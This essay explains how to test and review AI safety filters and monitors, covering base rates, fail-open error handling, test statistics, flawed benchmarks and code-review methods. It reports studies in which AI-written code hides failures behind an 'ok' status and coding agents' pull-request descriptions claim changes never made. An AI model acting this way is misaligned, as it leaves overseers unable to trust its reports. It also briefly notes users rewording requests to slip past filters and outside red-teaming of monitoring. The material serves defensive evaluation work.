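As a made-up example, suppose a chatbot writes a million replies a day and 100 of them are harmful. Its filter blocks 99% of the harmful replies, but also 1% of the harmless ones.

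| | Blocked | Shown |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful replies (100) | 99 | 1 |
| Harmless replies (999,900) | 9,999 | 989,901 |

Someone who read 300 randomly chosen replies a day from those the filter shows would find a harmful one about once in nine years. Users complain about the harmless replies that get blocked, which make up 99% of all blocked replies. Overall accuracy doesn't help either, because this filter classifies 99% of replies correctly, while one that showed everything would classify about 99.99% correctly.

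Ordinary traffic therefore contains too few harmful cases to test with, and developers have to collect or invent them. The people or AI agents that the tool is meant to stop may still do something the developers didn't think of. A user who wants instructions for a weapon can reword the request until it gets through, and if the filter is open source, can read the code and the tests first. Most software doesn't face inputs that change in response to its defences. Even a large company's tools have this problem. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) reports that outside testers found gaps in OpenAI's internal monitoring as it stood on 21 July 2026.

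People also disagree about the right answer. An explanation of how to pick a lock may be fine to give a hobbyist and harmful to give a burglar, but a test needs a single expected result. Passing the test therefore shows that a filter agrees with whoever chose the labels. If two sensible people label 300 replies and disagree about 30 of them, a filter that passes all 300 tests based on one person's labels will match only 90% of the other's.

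### Failing open

`is_safe` fails open, but a safety tool can instead fail closed. A filter that fails closed blocks the reply, and a monitor might stop the agent until somebody has looked. Failing closed is safer, but users notice at once, because an outage of the judge also takes down the chatbot.

An evaluation harness can also fail open through the way it counts errors. Suppose it sends a model 1,000 dangerous questions, and the grader crashes on 200 of the replies and marks 100 of the other 800 as harmful. A harness that counts every crash as a harmless reply will report a harmful-reply rate of 10%. The true rate could be anything from 10% to 30%, and it may well be near the top of that range if the grader crashed because it refused to discuss dangerous material.

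In *AIRA*, Parris (2026) argues that AI-written code is especially prone to hiding failures. In the paper's example, a function tries to save some data. If the save fails, the function logs a warning but still returns the status "ok". Parris suggests that this tendency comes from training, because people who rate a model's code penalize a crash more than a wrong or incomplete result, so the model learns to write programs that keep running.

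To look for the pattern, Parris built AIRA, a scanner that reads code without running it and applies 15 checks, two of which need a person. The check on exception handling looks for code that catches an error and carries on without properly reporting the failure. A pilot compared 300 files from coding agents' merged pull requests with 300 human-written files from repositories that had been inactive since before 2022. Each group had 100 Python, 100 JavaScript and 100 TypeScript files. Parris then ran a larger comparison that matched files by language and size and used at most four from any repository.

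| | AI-written | Human-written |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot: exception-handling failures (300 files each) | 61 | 43 |
| Pilot: high-severity findings of all kinds | 80 | 61 |
| Matched comparison: exception-handling failures (955 files each) | 263 | 185 |
| Matched comparison: high-severity findings of all kinds | 415 | 231 |

The pilot is weak evidence. In samples this small, a gap of 61 to 43 could be chance. Across all severities, the human files had more findings than the AI files, 279 to 252. Human TypeScript had 32 high-severity findings and AI-written TypeScript had 15, but 22 of the 32 came from a single file. Without that file, the human total would fall to 10, below the AI total, and the AI excess across all three languages would rise from 1.3 times to about twice. The human TypeScript came from only six repositories, so there was little other code to balance an unusual file.

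The matched comparison deserves more weight because its human files came from 279 repositories instead of 21. In it, the AI-written files had more high-severity findings in all three languages. But human files did worse on background tasks (96 failures against 80), and the two groups were about level on several other checks, so the scanner doesn't simply penalize all agent-written code.

These are counts of suspicious patterns, and Parris says that not every one is a defect. For example, the checks would flag a recipe chatbot that deliberately shows unfiltered replies during an outage. Parris also chose the checks because they seemed likely to catch AI-written code. The matching ignored what the files were for, even though code that calls outside services needs more error handling than code that does arithmetic. The comparison also doesn't test the explanation about training. It does suggest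 that the agents in the sample hid errors more often than people did, perhaps by around 40%, and that people often hid them too.

A language model may not help much in finding such code. Parris gave MiniMax M2 three files on which the scanner had reported 22 failed checks. The model agreed with five and passed the other 17. That is a tiny sample from one model, and the scanner may have been wrong in some of the 17 cases. But AI-written tests also do worst on error-handling blocks, so the tests and an AI review could easily miss the same fault.

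### How much 300 passed cases prove

Suppose a filter running with the real judge model blocks all 300 harmful requests in a test. If the filter misses a share *p* of the harmful requests it will face, and the 300 are independent random draws from those requests, the chance that it blocks all 300 is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. That chance is about 0.2% for a miss rate of 2% and about 5% for a miss rate of 1%. Any rate above 1% would have produced at least one miss more than 95% of the time, so statisticians say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below 1%.

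For *n* cases without a miss, setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives the limit

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which is roughly 3/*n*.

The shortcut works because the natural logarithm of 20 is almost exactly 3. It is a little too pessimistic when *n* is small.

| Independent cases, no misses | Upper limit on the miss rate | Shortcut, 3/*n* |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% |
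| 300 | 1.0% | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

A 1% limit on the miss rate offers less protection than it seems to if an attacker can keep trying. If a filter misses 1% of attempts at random, someone who makes 300 independent attempts has a 95% chance of getting at least one through. Real attackers also learn from their failures and can reuse whatever works.

The 300 cases have to be independent, and cases that an agent writes in a few minutes probably won't be. Suppose they consist of 10 attacks, each worded 30 ways, and the filter either catches every version of an attack or misses every version. The suite then contains only 10 independent cases, and the upper limit on the miss rate is 26%.

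The versions will usually be partly correlated. Survey statisticians deal with the same problem when they interview several people from each household. For groups of 30, they divide the number of cases by 1 + 29*r*, where *r* is the correlation between two members of a group. With a correlation of 0.1, the 300 cases count as about 77 independent cases, and the limit rises to about 4%. A reviewer who sees "300 passed" also needs to know how many different attacks were tested, which the test count doesn't show.

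Tests that never call the real judge don't count as cases in this calculation, even if there are 300 of them. The limit also doesn't hold if an agent kept revising the filter until all 300 cases passed, because the filter has then been fitted to those cases. Measuring how often it misses requires fresh ones.

The 1% and 26% limits apply only to attacks like those in the sample. `deletes_files` would flag all of 3,000 commands that begin with `rm`, which puts its miss rate for such commands below 0.1%, but it would still miss every deletion by `find`. Likewise, a filter tested only on English requests may do much worse in Welsh, and adding more English cases won't reveal that. Nobody can draw a random sample of the attacks that people will invent next year, so this uncertainty remains however large the test suite is.

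### Benchmarks with faulty tests

Tools that measure AI models can have faulty tests even after careful checking. SWE-bench Verified, the programming benchmark on which Claude Opus 4.5 passed 80%, is a well-documented case. OpenAI used it to help track capabilities under its Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks from its models, so faults in the benchmark could affect safety decisions.

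Each of its 500 problems comes from an issue that developers had already resolved in one of 12 Python projects. A model receives the old code and a description of the issue, and writes a fix. The fix counts as correct if it passes tests that the model never sees. Some of these tests come from the developers' own fix, and the rest are regression tests.

OpenAI chose the benchmark's 500 problems after three software engineers had independently reviewed each of 1,699 candidates. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, was confident that only 5% to 10% of the 500 were flawed.

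In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* reported an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem. They found serious flaws in the tests or the description of 59.4% of them. In 35.5%, the tests accepted only one way of writing the fix. For example, the tests for a problem in pylint, a Python code checker, import a function called `get_annotation`. That name isn't in the description, so a correct fix that uses another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that weren't in the description.

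The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, since OpenAI picked problems that a strong model kept failing. But even if all the others are sound, 82 of the 500 problems are flawed, or 16%, which is well above Epoch AI's estimate.

Those flaws made models look worse than they were, but another made them look better. The problems and their solutions are public, and every frontier model that OpenAI tested could reproduce details of some of them. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. The tests for one of them required a parameter, `edit_only`, that the problem description didn't explicitly ask for. The model's reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from Django's release notes. The score therefore partly reflected what a model had memorised, even though the tests ran exactly as intended.

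OpenAI recommended that developers switch to another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken too. Some have tests that are too strict, and others have tests that check too little, so an incomplete fix can pass. Human reviewers chose tests that check too little as the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, while a review by AI agents with a final human judgement put the figure at 4.1%. Both reviews looked at the same flagged tasks, so even experts with time and training disagree about which tests are adequate.

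The best pass rate on the 731 public tasks had reached 80.3%. If only about 70% of the tasks are sound, the model with that score must have passed broken tasks that make up at least a tenth of the benchmark. It could have passed them by guessing well, by remembering the original fix, or because the tests accepted incomplete fixes.

Project maintainers can also judge whether a fix is good. Four active maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 AI-written patches (proposed code changes), nearly all of which had passed the benchmark's tests, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written each one. They also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had already accepted, and would have accepted only 68% of them. Even allowing for this strictness, they would have rejected roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests.

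Some of the rejections were about style, which the tests weren't meant to measure. In others the patch failed to solve the reported problem or broke something else, which a grader should catch. The models ranged from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, so the rejection rate may well be lower for current ones. The models also had no chance to revise their work after feedback, as a human contributor normally would. The result is better evidence of the gap between passing tests and acceptable work than of how good agents can be.

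The maintainers also checked a few patches that had failed the tests. They found only one issue out of 27 in which the tests had rejected a valid patch. This finding and OpenAI's audit, which seem to conflict, could both be right if the bad tests are concentrated in the hardest-looking problems. OpenAI had focused on the problems where over-strict tests were most likely, and 27 issues is a small sample.

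### Faults in the set-up

An evaluation can also give a misleading result when its tests and scoring work properly, if somebody sets up the experiment wrongly. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures hacking ability with cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks that a model tries to take over. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes AISI's hardest range so far, which had no deliberately planted way in. With their cyber safeguards switched off, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took over the range in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

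The institute's range took five months to design, build and secure, according to Constantin (2026) in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. SpecterOps, a specialist security firm, helped to build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Even so, Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that a configuration mistake gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than AISI intended. The models had no passwords or other login credentials, but they effectively began as an attacker with a foothold in the network.

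A test of the scoring code would not have revealed this mistake, because the models did take over the network. The result is good evidence that both Astra models can get from a foothold to full control of a hardened network, but weaker evidence that they can break in from outside. If GPT-5.6 Sol had the same head start, the gap between the models still holds. Thesis9 reports that AISI will test the two starting points separately in the next version.

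AISI's mistake made the models look more capable than a correct set-up might have, which is the less dangerous kind of error in a safety test. A mistake that cut off a tool the models needed would have made them look safer, and people scrutinize a failed attack less than a successful one.

Irregular, a company that tests models for OpenAI, had a different configuration fault. It meant to isolate its hacking exercises from the public internet, but OpenAI reports that a mistake in the testing environment gave the models access. A model with that access could look up a solution, which would invalidate its score, or, worse, act on real systems. The isolation depended on network settings, so even a perfect set of unit tests for the exercises and their scoring could have passed despite the fault.

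## What a reviewer can do with a safety repository

Irregular's fault was in network settings, and nobody would have found it by reading the exercises or their tests. Many faults in a small filter or monitor are easier to find. A reviewer can look for them using the five steps below, which are ordered roughly from quickest to slowest. For a tool of a few hundred lines, the first step takes minutes, while the last can take weeks if nobody has used the tool yet.

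### Compare the description with the code

A reviewer can list the readme's claims, such as "retries the judge three times" or "logs every blocked reply", and look for the code that does each one. The test suite is little help with this, because an agent that left out a feature probably left out its test too.

Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, compared descriptions with code changes in 23,247 pull requests by five coding agents. They used a score built from simple clues, such as whether a description mentioned tests when no test file had changed. The score flagged 406 pull requests (1.7%) as clear mismatches. They also sorted by hand 432 pull requests whose descriptions were partly or wholly wrong. The most common problem was claiming changes the agent hadn't made, which occurred in 45.4% of these descriptions.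 Another 22.0% left out significant changes.

Most descriptions were therefore roughly accurate, though 1.7% is a loose estimate. In a hand-checked sample, the score missed nearly half of the clear mismatches, and about a quarter of its alarms were false. It is also based only on length, file types and the general kind of task. If a description read "blocks the reply when the judge is unavailable" but the code showed the reply anyway, the score would not flag the error, though a person who read the `except` line would notice it.

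Code comments are claims too, and the reviewer has to check them in the same way. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, tested AI reviewers on code changes with known bugs. In one case, from the browser-automation tool Selenium, every model approved a faulty condition. A comment and the change description both stated what the condition was meant to do, and the models took that as evidence that it did.

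### Break the code on purpose

If a test suite checks what a function does, some test should fail when the function does nothing. A reviewer can try this by deleting the function's body, or replacing it with a fixed return value if it needs one, and running the tests. *Will My Tests Tell Me If I Break This Code?* (2016) introduced the technique. A function is "pseudo-tested" if the tests run it but none fails after its body is deleted or replaced.

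Vera-Pérez, Danglot and colleagues (2018), in *A Comprehensive Study of Pseudo-tested Methods*, tried it on 28,808 functions in 21 open-source Java projects and found that 9% were pseudo-tested. The share ranged from 1% to 46% across projects. One such function, in Apache Commons IO, copies whatever it receives to two outputs, and its test checked that the outputs matched. With the copying code deleted, both outputs were empty, so the test still passed.

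This crude method can find gaps that ordinary mutation testing misses. In jsoup, an HTML library, a mutation tool made 69 mutants of one function, and the tests killed them all. Yet no test failed when Vera-Pérez and colleagues emptied the function. All 69 mutants had crashed the program, and a crash makes a test fail even if the test checks nothing.

Many pseudo-tested functions are harmless. Developers from three of the projects looked at 101 of them and thought only 30 were worth more testing. A reviewer can skip functions that format log lines and empty only those that make or carry out decisions. If all the tests still pass after the reviewer empties a monitor's `send_alert` function, they are no evidence that anybody would get a warning.

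A reviewer can then plant subtler faults where the tests seem weak. Ordinary mutation tools generate faults without regard to the tests. Kiele, Saad and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing*, gave language models a short Python function with its description and tests, and asked for a subtle bug that would pass every test. They then used a much larger hidden test suite to check whether the result really was a bug.

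The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, succeeded on 144 of 164 functions in one benchmark (88%) and 299 of 378 in another (79%). Without seeing the tests, it succeeded on 12% and 23%. Of the mutants made by mutmut, only 4% and 6% were real faults that the tests missed. But the functions averaged only eight tests each in the first benchmark and three in the second, which left plenty of gaps to find, and it would be harder to get a fault past a thorough suite. Even so, a single success gives the reviewer a specific fault to think about, which is more useful than a percentage.

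Meta's ACH system starts from a written concern, such as a description of an earlier privacy bug. A language model writes versions of the code with similar bugs, discards any that behave just like the original, and writes tests that pass on the original and fail on a faulty version. *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta* (Foster, Harper and colleagues, 2025) reports results from running ACH on 10,795 classes (bundles of related functions) from Meta's apps. This produced 571 new tests, each of which caught a planted fault that existing tests had missed. A rule that kept only tests covering new lines of code would have discarded 277 of them. Engineers accepted 73% of the tests they reviewed, though they considered only 36% relevant to privacy.

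ACH's tests have to pass on the present program, so they can catch future faults but not one that already exists. A reviewer who applies the same idea by hand can also find existing faults. For example, a reviewer who writes down "a reply reaches the user without a score" and then looks for a place in `is_safe` to introduce that fault will find it already there.

### Read a sample of assertions

Reading a random sample of tests is a poor way to review safety tooling. If one test in a suite of 300 checks what happens when the judge crashes, a random sample of 20 has about a 7% chance of including it. A reviewer can find it in seconds by searching the test names for words like "error", "timeout" and "crash".

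Seemann offers some quick checks for generated tests, though he calls his list preliminary. A test should be short, and it shouldn't contain loops or branches unless it repeats one check over a list of inputs. Repeated runs should give the same result. An unusually slow test may be waiting on a timer, which often makes its result unreliable. He would also run static analysis on the tests and look for comments that switch off its warnings.

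The rule about branches is sound because a test with two paths can pass by taking the one that checks nothing. Vera-Pérez and colleagues found an example in Apache Commons Collections, where a test called an operation that should always raise an error and caught the error. When they deleted the operation's body, no error occurred and the test still passed. They fixed the test by adding one line that makes it fail if the call returns normally.

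These checks find badly built tests but not wrong answers. `test_judge_crash` looks well built because it is two lines long, runs quickly, has no branches and gives the same result every time. The reviewer also has to ask how tightly each assertion constrains the code's behavior and where its expected answer came from.

Jhanglani and colleagues call an assertion weak if it checks only that something exists, has a certain type or meets a yes-or-no condition. That is a sensible guide for a function that returns a report with ten fields, but `is_safe` has only two possible answers, so asserting that the answer is `True` is already as strict as possible. The problem is that nobody has said why `True` is right. A link to a written requirement would give the reason, and without one the reviewer has to judge whether the answer makes sense. For example, the SciPy test in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated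 Tests for Regression Testing* required an ordinary call to raise an error, which would look odd to anyone who knew what the function was for.

A reviewer can also check whether any test calls the real judge rather than a mock. Hora and Robbes found that agents use mocks more heavily even within the same repositories, so the difference isn't just a result of people using agents on projects that need more mocks.

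### Write cases from the stated purpose

A reviewer can read what the tool is for and then, without looking at the code, write down five or ten situations and the right answer for each. Avoiding the code helps for the same reason that having an independent author write the tests does. For a filter, the list might include a crashed judge, an empty reply, a very long reply and a harmful reply in Welsh.

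Property-based tests, the kind that found the bugs in NumPy and pandas, extend a short list cheaply. The documentation for `harm_score` gives scores from 0 to 1, which suggests the rule that `is_safe` should allow a reply only if its score is at least 0 and below 0.5. With the Hypothesis library, the test is short:

```python
from unittest.mock import patch
from hypothesis import given, strategies as st
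from safety import is_safe

@given(st.floats())
def test_score_range(score: float) -> None:
    with patch("safety.harm_score", return_value=score):
        assert is_safe("any text") is (0 <= score < 0.5)
```

Hypothesis generates scores of all sizes, including negative ones, and the test fails on a score such as -1.0. Because -1.0 is below 0.5, `is_safe` shows the reply. This could matter in practice because some programs return -1 to mean "no answer". None of the earlier tests tried a score outside the normal range.

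Fuzzing needs more care with safety tools. A fuzzer usually looks for crashes, but `is_safe` catches every error, so a fuzzer could run for a week and report nothing. The reviewer has to define what counts as a failure, such as `is_safe` returning `True` after the judge has raised an error.

None of this tests whether the judge's scores are right, and often there is no known correct score to compare them with. Sion and April mention metamorphic testing for such cases, which compares two outputs of the same program with each other. If the judge scores a harmful reply at 0.9, adding "Have a nice day!" to the end shouldn't lower the score to 0.2. This takes longer and costs money, since it needs the real judge and several runs to allow for random variation.

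### Ask who has run the tool, and what it missed

Real use is valuable evidence, but "it works well for us" is weak evidence because users seldom see the cases a filter misses. A reviewer should ask how many harmful cases the tool has processed, who identified them, and which ones it missed. "It missed 3 of 120, all of them in Welsh" is more reassuring than "no known misses" because someone must have checked for misses. The number of cases also matters, since a small number can't establish a very low miss rate.

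If nobody has run the tool on real data, the reviewer can try it on old chatbot logs and have people read some of the replies it passed. This step takes the most work, because harmful replies are rare and people have to read many replies to find them.

### The five steps on `is_safe`

Suppose the readme for `is_safe` promises that the filter "blocks harmful replies", and the repository has the four tests described earlier.

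| What the reviewer does | Result |
|---|---|
| Compares the readme with the code | The code blocks replies with high scores; the readme doesn't mention crashes |
| Replaces the function with `return True`, then `return False` | At least one test fails each time |
| Runs the four ordinary mutants | The tests kill all four |
| Asks a model for a bug that passes the tests | It could send the judge an empty string, which no test would notice |
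| Searches the test names for "crash" | `test_judge_crash` expects `True`, with no reason given |
| Writes a case in which the judge crashes | The requirement says `False`; the function returns `True` |
| Asks how many unscored replies users saw last month | Nobody knows, because the function keeps no record |

Mutation testing passes the filter but takes the most computing time of the checks here. A reviewer can ask "What should happen when the judge crashes?" and check the answer against the code in about a minute. For a safety tool, that question is worth asking first, about every outside component that could fail.

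Some evidence suggests that short questions like this are useful. Becker, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta*, used language models to write tests that passed on the old version of a program and failed on a proposed change. They sent 41 engineers a short message asking whether the difference was intended. Eight of the differences were real bugs, and four of those would have caused serious failures. Engineers who had intended the change could say so within minutes. The share of real bugs would probably be lower elsewhere, because Meta's system concentrated on high-risk changes. The system also compares a program only with its earlier version, so it would not flag a crash branch that had been wrong from the start.

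### When authors optimise for the new checks

If reviewers begin to rely on mutation scores, authors will tell their agents to raise them, as some already do. One of the prompts in *Evaluating the effectiveness of class-level LLM-generated test suites in Python* tells the model to aim for 100% line coverage and "mutation resistance". In *Test vs Mutant*, Chang, Fang and colleagues (2026) pit an agent that writes mutants the current tests miss against another that writes tests to kill them.

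This does improve the tests, so it isn't cheating. Chang and colleagues report a fault detection rate about 9% higher than the best earlier tool based on a language model. But their system treats the current program as bug-free, so on `is_safe` it would tend to keep `test_judge_crash`. High mutation scores may soon be as common as high coverage, and be equally weak evidence that the program is correct.

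Jessica Hullman's *Stop Treating Metascientific Heuristics as Quality Filters in AI Review* (2026) makes a similar argument about using AI to review scientific papers. Hullman accepts basic integrity checks, such as those for fake citations or for code that doesn't reproduce a paper's numbers. A paper that fails one has a problem, but it can pass them all and still be poor. Hullman objects to ranking papers by signs associated with good science, such as whether a result replicates or whether the researchers published their analysis plan in advance.

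Such signs can come apart from the truth. A false result may replicate every time if each repetition makes the same measurement error, and a real effect may fail to replicate in a study that is too small. Rewarding the signs also changes what authors do, because they put more effort into whatever reviewers check and less into things that are hard to check, like better theory. Hullman concludes that no review system based on such signs can be immune to gaming. People who propose one should therefore state what the sign is supposed to reveal, which decision depends on it, and how it could mislead. For a mutation score, that might look like this:

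| What to state | For a mutation score of 80% |
|---|---|
| What it should reveal | Whether the tests would notice a later change |
| Decision that depends on it | How much to retest by hand after each change |
| Assumption | The program is correct now, and the mutants resemble likely mistakes |
| When it misleads | The program is already wrong, as with `is_safe` |
| Likely misreading | "The code is 80% likely to be correct" |
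| How authors will adapt | Their agents will copy more of the program's output into tests |

The argument is stronger for science than for software, because nobody can look up whether a theory is true. A reviewer can test a safety filter directly by disconnecting the judge that scores replies and seeing whether a reply still appears. An author who prepares for that check by making the filter block unscored replies has fixed the filter. The reviewer's test cases can still lose their value if the author sees them beforehand, so it is better to keep them private and write new ones for the next version.

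### Whether AI reviewers can save the time

Reviewers who don't have an afternoon for each repository can use AI reviewers, which have improved a lot during 2026. Yang and colleagues tested them on 1,000 code changes from 98 GitHub repositories. Each change had introduced a bug that people later confirmed. An agent using Claude Opus 5 described the bug in one of its first five comments 71.9% of the time, compared with 47.7% for Claude Opus 4.6, which is about five months older. A review took about ten minutes and cost $2.97.

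Other results look much worse. *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (March 2026) found that AI reviewers raised only about 40% of the issues that human reviewers had raised. In *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026), the best systems found about a third of the known defects. The age of the models seems to explain much of the difference. GPT-5 mini found 33.7% of the defects in *CR-Bench-v2*. In the study by Yang and colleagues, it found 33.4% of the bugs that had escaped human review, while Opus 5 found 64.2%.

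Yang and colleagues also calculate that people and the best agent would together find 82.1% of the bugs, but they didn't observe anyone working with an agent. Human reviewers had caught half of the benchmark's bugs before the code was merged, so people score 50% by design, and the agent finds 64.2% of the other half.

A reviewer of safety tooling should expect agents to do worse than these figures suggest. On a company's private code, where more of the bugs depended on knowledge of the project, the agents scored up to 25.5% lower. Frontier models opened the faulty file in 95.6% of runs but correctly described the bug in only 56.2%. The agents spent most of their time reading and ran code in only about 8% of their steps.

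Reviewing a whole repository is harder than reviewing one change, because the reviewer has no indication of where the fault might be. In *PROBE* (2026), agents searched entire repositories, and the best one found 20.8% of the bugs that maintainers later fixed. The other bugs it reported were generally real. A reviewer using such an agent could therefore get a long, accurate list of bugs that leaves out the ones the repository's maintainers would care about most.

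A tool can also write helpful comments and still miss most faults. Pereira and colleagues rated 78.0% of the comments by Google's Gemini Code Assist as useful, but the tool found only 8.1% of the known defects. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) studied 54,713 comments by three AI reviewers on real projects. Developers marked between 54.8% and 72.9% of the comments as resolved, depending on the tool, but about a fifth of the resolved comments by Copilot, the most prolific of the three, were about documentation.

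AI is probably most useful for the mechanical parts of the procedure. An agent can match each claim in the readme to a line of code, empty each function in turn and run the tests, or try to plant a fault that the tests miss. The reviewer should tell it to run the code as well as read it. It may well flag the `return True` in `is_safe`, but it can't decide whether unscored replies are acceptable. When Cynthia and colleagues read 470 discussions of unresolved comments, the most common reason for rejecting a comment was that the developers had meant the code to work that way. Only the people responsible for the chatbot can say whether the crash branch is intentional. During the agent's ten-minute review, the reviewer can ask them, then disconnect the judge and send the filter one reply.
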